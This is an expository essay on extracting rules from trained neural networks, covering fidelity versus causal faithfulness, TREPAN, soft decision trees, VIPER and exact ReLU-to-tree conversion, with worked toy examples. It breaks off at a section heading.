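# Does extracting rules from neural networks recover the mechanism or only a story?

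## The difference between predicting a network and describing its mechanism

Rule extraction means restating a trained neural network as an explicit procedure that a person can read. The procedure, called a "rule" here, may be a list of if-then statements, a decision tree, a finite-state machine or a short program. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s. Its present form is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the internal computations of networks, especially language models.

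A network's mechanism is the intermediate quantities it computes and the way each one causes the next, up to the output. A rule extracted from the network can fail by giving different answers, or by reaching the same answers through steps the network does not take. The second failure is much harder to notice by comparing inputs and outputs.

### Units, weights and rules

A network consists of simple processing units with connections between them. At any moment each unit has an activation, a number that typically lies between 0 and 1. The activations of the input units stand for the case at hand (a patient's symptoms, say), and those of the output units stand for the network's answer. The units in between form one or more hidden layers. Every connection has a weight. To work out the activation of a hidden or output unit, one multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection,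 adds up the products, and adds the unit's bias, a constant that makes the unit more or less ready to switch on:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias

A transfer function then turns the total into an activation. The simplest is a threshold, which gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Most trained networks use smoother curves, because the usual training method must calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Training adjusts the weights and biases, step by step, until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the correct ones.

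Nobody chooses the numbers a network learns in training, and they are hard to interpret. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons: there are too many of them, hidden units combine their inputs in nonlinear ways, and a feature that means something to a person is often spread across many hidden units.

Craven also works through a case small enough to check by hand. A single output unit with a threshold has five on/off inputs, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. Three if-then rules describe exactly when it switches on:

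- x1, x2 and x3 are on;
- x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off;
- x1 and x3 are on and x5 is off.

The inputs in the second rule give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero, and the inputs it leaves out (x3 and x4) cannot lower the total. Without the condition on x5, the total could fall to −3, so the shorter rule would be false. Because this network has no hidden units, a rule that gives the right answers has few ways to be wrong about the steps, but a hidden layer would add more.

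### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two networks, P and Q, both have to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Each has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and all units use thresholds.

In P, h1 switches on when x1 is on and x2 is off (weights 1 and −1, bias −0.5), and h2 switches on in the reverse case (weights −1 and 1, bias −0.5). The output is on when h1 or h2 is on (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5).

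In Q, h1 is on when at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5), and h2 is on when both inputs are on (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5). The output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off (weights 1 and −1, bias −0.5).

| x1, x2 | P: h1, h2 | P: answer | Q: h1, h2 | Q: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

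Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which a rule and a network give the same answer. The rule "answer 1 if exactly one input is on" has 100% fidelity to both networks because it matches their answers on all four inputs.

If we give P and Q the input (1, 1) and set h2 to 0, leaving everything else to run as usual, their outputs differ. P still outputs 0 because its h2 was already 0. Q now outputs 1 because only h2 was keeping the output at 0. Setting an internal value and observing what changes downstream is called an intervention. If h2 stays at 0 on every input, P outputs 1 only when x1 is on and x2 is off, while Q outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on.

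### Three claims of increasing strength

The phrase "exactly one input is on" has no parts to compare with hidden units, so we can write it as a formula based on each network. P's formula is "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)", and Q's is "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)". The two are logically equivalent, and someone who extracts either formula from either network can make a stronger or weaker claim about it.

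The weakest claim is that the rule predicts the network's answers. Testing it means comparing the rule's answers with the network's over a set of cases, without looking inside the network. The comparison can cover every case when there are two on/off inputs, but thirty such inputs give over a billion cases, so in practice one tests a sample, and the result holds for inputs like those in the sample. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the rules "answers *horse* when there is a horse" and "answers *horse* when there is a watermark" would have scored alike on them.

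A stronger claim is that the parts of the rule correspond to parts of the network. To support this claim, one records the activations while the network runs and checks that each intermediate quantity in the rule can be read from them. This check distinguishes P from Q. P's hidden units are in the same state, (0, 0), when both inputs are off and when both are on, so one cannot read from that layer whether at least one input is on, as Q's formula requires. Q's hidden units are in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the intermediate quantities in P's formula cannot be read from them.

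Finding a match inside a network for each part of a formula does not show that the network uses the matching parts. We could add two hidden units to P, one that computes "x1 or x2" and one that computes "x1 and x2", and give both an outgoing weight of zero. Every part of Q's formula would then have a perfect match inside P, but neither unit would affect the answer. The same problem arises in language models, where researchers look for information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which a probe reads a concept accurately from the activations, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe found does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

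The strongest claim is that interventions have the effects the rule predicts. A test of this claim changes part of the rule and the matching part of the network in the same way, then compares the results. On the input (1, 1), setting "x1 and x2" to false in Q's formula changes the answer from 0 to 1, and setting h2 to 0 in Q has the same effect. In P with its spare units, setting the matching unit to 0 doesn't change the output, so Q's formula fails the test as a description of P. A rule that passes every such test has causal faithfulness, a property that the theory of causal abstraction defines formally.

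A single successful intervention is weak support for this. Setting h2 to 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) leaves the answers of both P and Q unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only those two inputs would find no difference between the networks. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about research on how language models refuse harmful requests. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about this intervention under the tested conditions, but not the claim that one has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around refusal.

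*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly divides the evidence into behavioural studies of what models know about grammar, probing studies, and interventional studies. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic only if it refers to real entities within the model, traces a step-by-step causal chain, makes testable predictions, and concerns the model itself rather than the system around it. By that standard, fidelity alone, however high, does not make a rule a mechanistic explanation.

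### Fitting, guiding and levels of analysis

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone extracted rules from neural networks. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first grammar, boys at another school learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. A grammar *fits* speech if it describes it truly, and *guides* speech if it helps cause it. Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned by it.

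The formulas for P and Q relate to the two networks roughly as the grammars relate to the boys. But for Quine a rule guides behaviour only if the one behaving knows the rule and can state it, and P and Q can't state anything. People want to make a claim about networks that falls between saying a rule describes behaviour and saying it guides behaviour in Quine's sense. Quine found this kind of claim in the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, who held that a rule can be implicitly at work even though nobody states it and an equivalent rule would describe the behaviour just as well. Quine distrusted this idea. "Implicit guidance is a moot enough idea to demand some explicit methodology", he wrote, and he asked for evidence in observable dispositions that go beyond accepting the right sentences.

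That demand is easier to meet for networks than for speakers, because anyone who has the weights can hold h2 at 0 and observe the result. P and Q behave differently under that intervention. But Quine's worry still applies whenever two accounts of a network agree under every intervention anyone has tried.

Budding applies a later version of the middle category, the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge*, to language models. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that helps cause the behaviour, even though the system contains no explicit statement of the rule. Conforming to a rule is a weaker condition. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about the shape of the pupils. New pictures, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, could decide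 between the two rules, but Budding points out that the rule that fits them would still describe only behaviour. Such a test can't decide between P's and Q's formulas, because they agree on every on/off input.

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, and used a cash register as his example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying from right to left. The lowest level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register on very different hardware. P and Q are the same at the top level but differ at the middle one. Doubling every weight and bias in P would leave all its activations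 unchanged, and is closer to a change of hardware.

Marr thought that behaviour could provide evidence about the algorithm. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information, and Marr used evidence of this kind from human vision to reject one of his own early models of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. P and Q can be tested in the same way. When both inputs are 0.6, a value neither network was built for, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. This result depends on the exact biases as well as the algorithm (Q would also output 0 if its h2 had a bias of −1.1), so it suggests that the algorithms differ but does not prove it.

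### What a predictive rule is good for

For many purposes, the weakest claim is enough. Someone who wants to know whether P ever outputs 1 when both inputs are on can use either formula. Marr thought the top level was the most important for understanding, and compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers.

A predictive rule can also teach people something about the data. Craven's algorithm TREPAN queries a network and fits a decision tree to its answers. Where networks predicted better than ordinary decision-tree methods, the extracted trees were also more accurate than the trees those methods learned directly from the data, and about as simple. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, expected that in some domains a symbolic description might generalise more robustly. Neither benefit requires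 the rule to follow the network's own steps.

The mechanism matters once somebody wants to alter the network or rely on it outside the range of the tests. A rule that covers only the network's answers does not show what deleting h2 would do. Budding describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues located the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris inside a language model and changed Paris to Berlin. The model then responded as if the tower stood in Berlin, for instance by placing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Meng and colleagues could not have worked out where to make the edit from a rule that only matched the model's answers, however closely it matched them.

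### From expert systems to circuits

The first extraction methods came out of work on expert systems, programs that give advice from a stored base of knowledge. In 1988 Gallant proposed using neural networks to build such a base from examples. The same year, Saito and Nakano (1988), in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, presented a system for diagnosis ("PDP", parallel distributed processing, was then a common name for neural networks). According to Craven, they tested a candidate rule with two queries. They first switched on only the inputs that the rule required to be on and noted the network's answer. Then they also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off, and accepted the rule if the answer changed from yes to no. This test could accept rules that were too general. Suppose the network answers yes only when x1 is on and x2, x3 and x4 are all off. A search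 that allowed only two "off" conditions could accept a rule that left out x4, and that rule would not even predict the network's answers correctly. Gallant later devised a stricter test, which worked out the range of output activations that a rule's conditions allowed. It accepted only valid rules but missed some of the most general ones.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* covers later work that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks in 1992, and work that extracted refined rules in 1993 from networks that started with human knowledge built in. Thrun's 1995 method tightened Gallant's ranges by working backward from the output as well as forward from the inputs. TREPAN appeared in Craven's thesis in 1996.

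Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, trace how later methods developed. Tools such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a given one, explained single decisions without reference to internal steps. Probes and pictures of attention (the operation by which a language model moves information between words) examined the network's internals but did not establish whether the network used what they found. Work on circuits tries to answer that question. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour. They test the proposal by intervening on the network. Joshi and colleagues date this work to papers by Olah and colleagues in 2020, Elhage and colleagues in 2021 and Wang and colleagues in 2023.

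Researchers who look inside a network can still disagree about its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two groups, in 2023 and 2024, gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model that describe contradictory mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without first interpreting either one. It has so far been tested on toy models and pre-trained language models.

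## Decision trees fitted to a network's answers, from TREPAN to distillation

One way to extract a rule from a network is to feed it inputs, record its answers and fit a rule to them. This is query-based extraction, which the older literature calls "pedagogical", and the rule it produces is often a decision tree. To use a decision tree, one starts at the top node (the root), applies its test to the input and follows the branch for the result to the next node, repeating this until reaching a leaf, which holds the answer.

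Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, the best-known early method for fitting a decision tree to a network's answers, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Craven noted in a footnote to his thesis that the name also stands for "trees parroting networks".

### How TREPAN builds a tree

Ordinary tree-learning programs, such as C4.5, work from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test splits the examples between branches, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few. TREPAN can use the network as an oracle that labels any input, so it never runs short of labelled examples.

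TREPAN begins by running the training examples through the network and labelling each one with the network's answer, right or wrong. At this point the tree is a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test and two new leaves, each time choosing the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% and agrees on 55% scores 0.045, so TREPAN expands it first.

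TREPAN requires a minimum number of cases at a leaf before it chooses a test there (at least 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments). If there are too few, it generates more. Each generated case must satisfy every test on the path from the root to the leaf. If those tests are "x1 is on" and "x2 or x3 is on", for instance, the case must have x1 on and at least one of x2 and x3 on. Within these limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately at random from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. The network then labels the case.

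The tests are m-of-n rules. The test 2-of-{a, not b, c} holds when at least two of its three conditions are true. There are too many such tests to try them all, so TREPAN uses hill climbing, a search that makes one small improvement after another until none is left. It starts from the single-feature test that best separates the network's answers. It can then add a condition and either keep m the same (2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}) or raise m by one (2-of-{a, b, c} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c, d}).

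TREPAN has two stopping criteria. First, a node stays a leaf if the network very probably gives the same answer to almost all the cases that reach it. TREPAN keeps querying until the probability that the most common answer has a share below 1 − ε is less than δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, and by the formula in Craven's thesis this takes 52 cases that all get the same answer. The second criterion is a cap on the number of tests in the tree, which they set at 15. The cap keeps the tree readable, since in some domains only a very large tree would reach high fidelity.

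### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters, which are DNA sequences where the reading of a gene starts (468 examples), recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA (20,000 examples), and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members). They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples held back from training.

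| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

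The trees were more accurate than C4.5's, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. The fidelity figures are harder to judge, partly because they have no baseline, such as how often C4.5's trees agreed with the same networks.

Counting tests makes TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because one m-of-n test can list many conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter tree has 23.8 conditions and C4.5's has 11.2, though TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's (36.0 against 155.0). A later protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has only two tests, but they are an 11-of-13 and a 14-of-28. Writing out the second as a list of "and" combinations would take over 40 million of them.

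In the promoter row, the tree agrees with the correct answers (87.6%) more often than with the network it is supposed to describe (85.7%). Each task has two possible answers, so whenever the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. This lets us calculate the share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeats, which is about 90% for heart disease but only about 40% for promoters. The promoter tree would therefore be a poor guide to why that network makes mistakes.

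### Queries about cases that cannot occur

TREPAN draws each feature independently, but real features often depend on each other. Suppose a medical data set has one feature for "fever" and another for "temperature above 38". The two always agree, and each is on for half the patients. Half of TREPAN's invented patients will then have one without the other. With ten such pairs of features, only one invented patient in 1,024 could exist. The network gives answers for the rest too, but its training did not shape those answers, and TREPAN will use some of its few tests to reproduce them.

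Craven tried to reduce the problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach each node. Below a test for fever, nearly all those examples have a high temperature, so the invented ones will too. On the six classification tasks in the thesis, this refinement made almost no difference to fidelity. Leaving out the invented cases clearly lowered fidelity on three tasks, made little difference on two, and raised it considerably on the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines. Craven attributed the improvement to the many known dependencies among the telephone features, which made the invented cases misleading.

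But impossible cases can help show what a network depends on. If queries to Budding's horse classifier varied horses and watermarks independently, some would include horses without watermarks, and the answers would show which of the two it relied on. Craven had a different aim. He wanted the tree to be right where real cases are likely to fall, which is sensible for prediction.

### What the tests could correspond to

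Networks P and Q both detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but they do it in different steps. At least two small trees have 100% fidelity to both networks. One tree tests x1 and then, on either branch, x2. Its path "x1 on, x2 off" matches P's hidden unit h1, and its path "x1 off, x2 on" matches P's h2. The other tree tests 1-of-{x1, x2} and then 2-of-{x1, x2}, and Q's two hidden units compute these same tests.

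P and Q give identical answers to every query, so TREPAN builds the same tree for both if it uses the same random draws. That tree can match the hidden units of at most one of them. Which one it matches, if either, depends on details of the search, such as the score TREPAN uses to compare tests.

An m-of-n test works like a threshold unit that weights every condition equally, so one could run the network and check whether any hidden unit switches on exactly when the test holds. If a unit did, intervening on it would show whether the network used it. TREPAN can't do this because it has access only to the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik considered this restriction a strength because it lets TREPAN work on any network and even on other kinds of classifier. But Craven suggested, as future work, that a network's structure might supply higher-level features for the tree to test.

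### Soft decision trees

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that work on the topic surged in the 1990s, declined, and revived in recent years. Most of the methods suit only shallow networks. Query-based methods don't have this limit, because they use only the network's answers and not its layers.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, deliberately fitted a tree to a network's outputs. They argued that the effect of one hidden unit in a deep network depends on all the others in its layer, and that it seemed "wise to abandon the idea" of explaining decisions through individual units. Instead, they used distillation, which trains a second, usually simpler, model on the first model's output probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than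 the answers alone. For example, if a network gives a handwritten 3 some chance of being an 8, the second model can learn that the two digits have similar shapes.

Their trees are "soft" because each test gives a probability instead of a yes or no. At inner node i, the probability of taking the right-hand branch for input x is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where wᵢ is a filter with one weight for each input, bᵢ is a bias, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Every leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Frosst and Hinton chose the depth of the tree in advance and trained all the filters together, as one trains a network. They also added a penalty for nodes that sent nearly everything down one branch, because training otherwise tended to get stuck. To classify a case, they used only the leaf that the case was most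 likely to reach, so that the explanation was the list of filters along one path.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the correct labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy, while the network reached 99.21%. A tree trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions reached 96.76%. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting outcomes from Connect 4 positions, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a data set of letters.

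Frosst and Hinton gave no fidelity scores, but the accuracies limit what those scores could be. On MNIST, the tree must have agreed with the network on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. On the letters, the tree learned from a group of networks with 95.9% accuracy and could have agreed with them on at most 85.1% of cases.

Frosst and Hinton did not claim that the nodes of their soft tree match units in the network, although a node has the same form as a unit in the first hidden layer, a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve. They wrote that the tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way", and they proposed using the tree in place of the network. The explanation is then true of the model that makes the decision, but accuracy on MNIST falls by about 2.5 percentage points. How readable the explanation is depends on the filters. In a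 smaller tree of depth 4, one node separates 3s from 8s with a filter that detects ink in the two places where a 3 would have to close up to become an 8. But a path through the depth-8 tree involves eight filters with 784 weights each.

### A claim to mirror the computation

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) made a stronger claim for their trees in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, writing that a tree "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model" as long as it is a good approximation.

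Their algorithm resembles TREPAN but generates new cases from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the training inputs. Features are independent within each component of the mixture, but two features can both tend to be high in one component and low in another, so the mixture captures some of the correlations that TREPAN's marginals miss. At each node, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node, has the model label them, and picks the single-feature test that best separates the labels.

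They measured fidelity mainly with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the model's positive answers that the tree finds with the share of the tree's positive answers that match the model's. For neural networks trained on three medical data sets, their trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842. Trees from CART, a standard learning program, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820.

Their main example makes the claim about computation hard to accept. The model was a random forest, which predicted diabetes risk by combining the votes of many trees. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and combined no votes, so it can't have reproduced the forest's steps, however well it matched the forest's answers.

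Bastani and colleagues also measured how much the tree changes from one extraction to the next. They extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and, for each pair, counted the share of corresponding nodes with exactly the same test. The share was 52% with 2,000 sampled cases per node and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for an older method. They proved that with enough samples the trees converge to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This convergence makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't bring the tree any closer to the model's own steps.

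The trees were still useful. One branch of the diabetes tree assigned a low risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and had probably received advice about diabetes. The pattern was present in both the data and the forest, and it would have led the forest to overlook patients who needed help. Bastani and colleagues found this without knowing anything about the forest's internal steps. They also compared the tree's answers with the model's on questions such as whether the predicted risk falls if a smoker stops smoking. These tests change the model's inputs to see what its predictions depend on, but they don't change its intermediate quantities.

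### Trees that replace a controller

Some networks are policies, which output an action for each state, rather than a label. Craven had already applied TREPAN to a policy that controlled lifts in a simulated building. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network in about 90% of states, and most disagreements came where the network gave stopping and continuing similar ratings.

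A tree that takes over the controls faces a further difficulty, because one wrong action can lead to states that the network would never have reached. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the current tree act, recording the states it gets into, adding the network's choice of action in each of them to the data, and fitting a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on it with an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state s the weight

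V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and V(s) is the same total if the network also chooses the first action. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER samples states in proportion to their weights, fits a tree, repeats these steps and keeps the tree that performs best.

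| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| Simulated running robot ("half-cheetah") | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that one policy can agree with the network more often than another and still perform worse, so high fidelity does not guarantee even that a tree can do the network's task well. In their example, the states form a line, and the network moves left for a long stretch, then takes one step down to a large reward. A policy that always moves left agrees with the network in every state except one, but it misses the step down and gets no reward. A policy that always moves right disagrees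 almost everywhere, yet it reaches another reward at the far end that is nearly as large.

The tree for simplified Pong had played 50 games perfectly when an automatic checker found a flaw in it. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss, although the original network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and then proved in under five seconds that it never loses. They could not prove this for the network, which might have had other flaws. The 50 perfect games had not revealed this difference between the tree and the network, and a proof about the tree would not have applied to the network.

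In Atari Pong, the network received screen images, while the tree received seven numbers that described the ball and the paddle. Whether the network computes the ball's position in its hidden layers is a question about its mechanism, but VIPER didn't depend on the answer, because the tree was going to replace the network.

Later work has mostly sought better controllers. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs badly when no tree can approximate the network well. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to settings with several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

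### Training the network to suit the tree

If a network is too complicated for a small tree, one can also change the network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did this with a method they called tree regularization. During training they minimised

prediction error + λ × Ω(W)

where W stands for the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. To calculate Ω, one fits a decision tree to the network's current answers and counts how many tests an average example passes through. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the accuracy setting for this fit stays fixed, which forces the tree to model the network well. A network with complicated behaviour then gets a long tree and a large penalty.

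Ordinary training can't use Ω directly, because fitting a tree gives no way to calculate how a small change in a weight affects Ω. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on 50 to 100 sets of weights at a time, each paired with its true path length, and replaced old examples as training went on.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated tree regularization on 500 points in a square divided by a parabola, with some of the labels near the curve deliberately wrong. The network had far more units than it needed. Two common penalties on the size of the weights gave either a complicated boundary or one too simple to predict well. Tree regularization gave a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps that predicted well and that a short tree can describe. They then applied the method to recurrent networks for treating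 sepsis and HIV, and reported that decision trees trained on their own were noticeably less accurate than the regularized networks.

The method makes a readable tree more likely to predict the network's answers, while keeping the network in use. Its effect on the mechanism is unknown, because Ω depends on the weights only through the network's answers. P and Q would therefore receive the same penalty. A network could lower Ω by learning to compute the tree's tests in its hidden units, or by reaching the same answers in a quite different way, and Wu and colleagues' two measures, prediction quality and path length, cannot distinguish these cases.

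### Exact conversion

One can also turn a network into a tree with no error by looking inside it. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) did this for networks of ReLU units in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, and Aytekin (2022) described another exact conversion. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Once one knows which hidden units are on, the rest is multiplication and addition, so the network reduces to a single linear formula.

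The tree therefore first tests whether the first hidden unit's total is above zero, then tests the second unit the same way, and so on through all the layers. Each path from root to leaf is one activation pattern, a list of which units are on and which are off. The leaf holds the network's linear formula for that pattern, so fidelity is 100% by construction.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One such network has no biases, two hidden units with totals x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, and an output that adds their activations.

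| First unit | Second unit | Condition on the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x2 > x1 | impossible |
| on | off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 |
| off | on | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 |
| off | off | x1 = x2 | 0 |

The conditions on one path contradict each other, so the algorithm deletes that path, leaving a tree with three leaves. This tree is easy to read, but the number of patterns doubles with each added hidden unit, from 1,024 with ten units to 1,048,576 with twenty.

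Deleting contradictory paths shrinks the exact tree a lot when there are few inputs. For a single hidden layer of n units and d inputs, a standard result in geometry limits the number of possible patterns to the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). Twenty units with two inputs can therefore have at most 211 patterns. With ten inputs the limit is 616,666, and with twenty or more the formula excludes no patterns. A ReLU network with 40 hidden units and 57 inputs, roughly the scale of the promoter task, could have about 1.1 trillion patterns, whereas TREPAN's trees for its promoter networks had about nine tests. Each test in the exact tree can also involve a weighted sum of all the inputs.

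In this kind of tree, the tests do correspond to hidden units, because the algorithm builds them from the weights. A version of the method for threshold units would give P and Q different trees. The exact tree can also predict some interventions, because holding a unit at 0 amounts to always taking its "off" branch. But the shortened tree can't predict interventions that follow a deleted path. In the small example, an experimenter can switch on both units by hand, but the tree has no leaf for that case because no input can do the same. The order of the tests within a layer is also arbitrary, since the network computes those units in parallel.

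Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a compromise called Extended C-Net. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the activations of the last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to translate the tree's tests back into conditions on the inputs. They found that its trees were the most compact, while exact conversion better preserved the network's structure and answers.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) uses the inside of the network to find a tree quickly. Learning a decision tree from queries alone is a hard computational problem. By using the network's structure as well as its answers, the paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm relies on a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that weighted sums of a network's activations reveal the quantities it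 works with. For a tree, the paper takes these quantities to be the paths that start at the root, each of which amounts to a statement such as "x1 is on and x2 is off".

This specifies what a tree's nodes could correspond to, and one could test it on TREPAN's trees too, by looking for each path in the network's activations. If a path couldn't be found, that would count against the tree as a description of the mechanism. Even if every path were found, the network might still not use them, as with P's spare units.

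## Rules read from weights and hidden units

TREPAN builds the same tree for networks P and Q because it uses only their answers. Weight-based extraction gives the two networks different rules. For each hidden and output unit, it uses the incoming weights to determine when that unit switches on. The rule for h1, for example, is "x1 is on and x2 is off" in P but "at least one input is on" in Q. Each rule describes a particular unit, so an experimenter can check it by examining that unit. The method also handles the two spare units we added to P. Each gets a rule but doesn't appear in the rule for the output, because its outgoing weight is zero.

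### The rules of a single unit

Craven's one-unit example has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 on the inputs x1 to x5, and a bias of −9. To find its rules, one looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that add up to more than 9, then checks whether x5 could bring the sum back down to 9 or less.

| Inputs that are on | Sum of weights | Surplus over 9 | Can x5 cancel it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
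| x1, x2 | 10 | 1 | yes | x1 and x2 and not x5 |
| x1, x3 | 10 | 1 | yes | x1 and x3 and not x5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 14 | 5 | no | x1 and x2 and x3 |

These rules have a shorter form. Let k be the number of these conditions that hold: x2 is on, x3 is on, x5 is off. If x1 is on, the unit's total is 4k − 7, which is above zero when k is at least 2. If x1 is off, the total is 4k − 13, which is never above zero. The unit therefore switches on exactly when x1 is on and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} holds.

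Both versions are right for all 32 inputs, but the unit computes one weighted sum rather than evaluating three conjunctions. When only x1 and x2 are on, the second conjunction in Craven's list (x1 and x2 and not x5) holds and the total is 1. When x1, x2, x3 and x5 are on, only "x1 and x2 and x3" holds, and the total is again 1. The unit therefore gives no way to tell which conjunction was responsible, and it has no activation that one could hold at 0 to disable one conjunction and leave the others working.

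The m-of-n version is closer to what happens inside the unit, because the total rises by 4 with each condition that holds. It also makes some changes to the unit easy to follow. For example, lowering the bias from −9 to −11 turns 2-of-3 into 3-of-3.

### SUBSET and its exponential search

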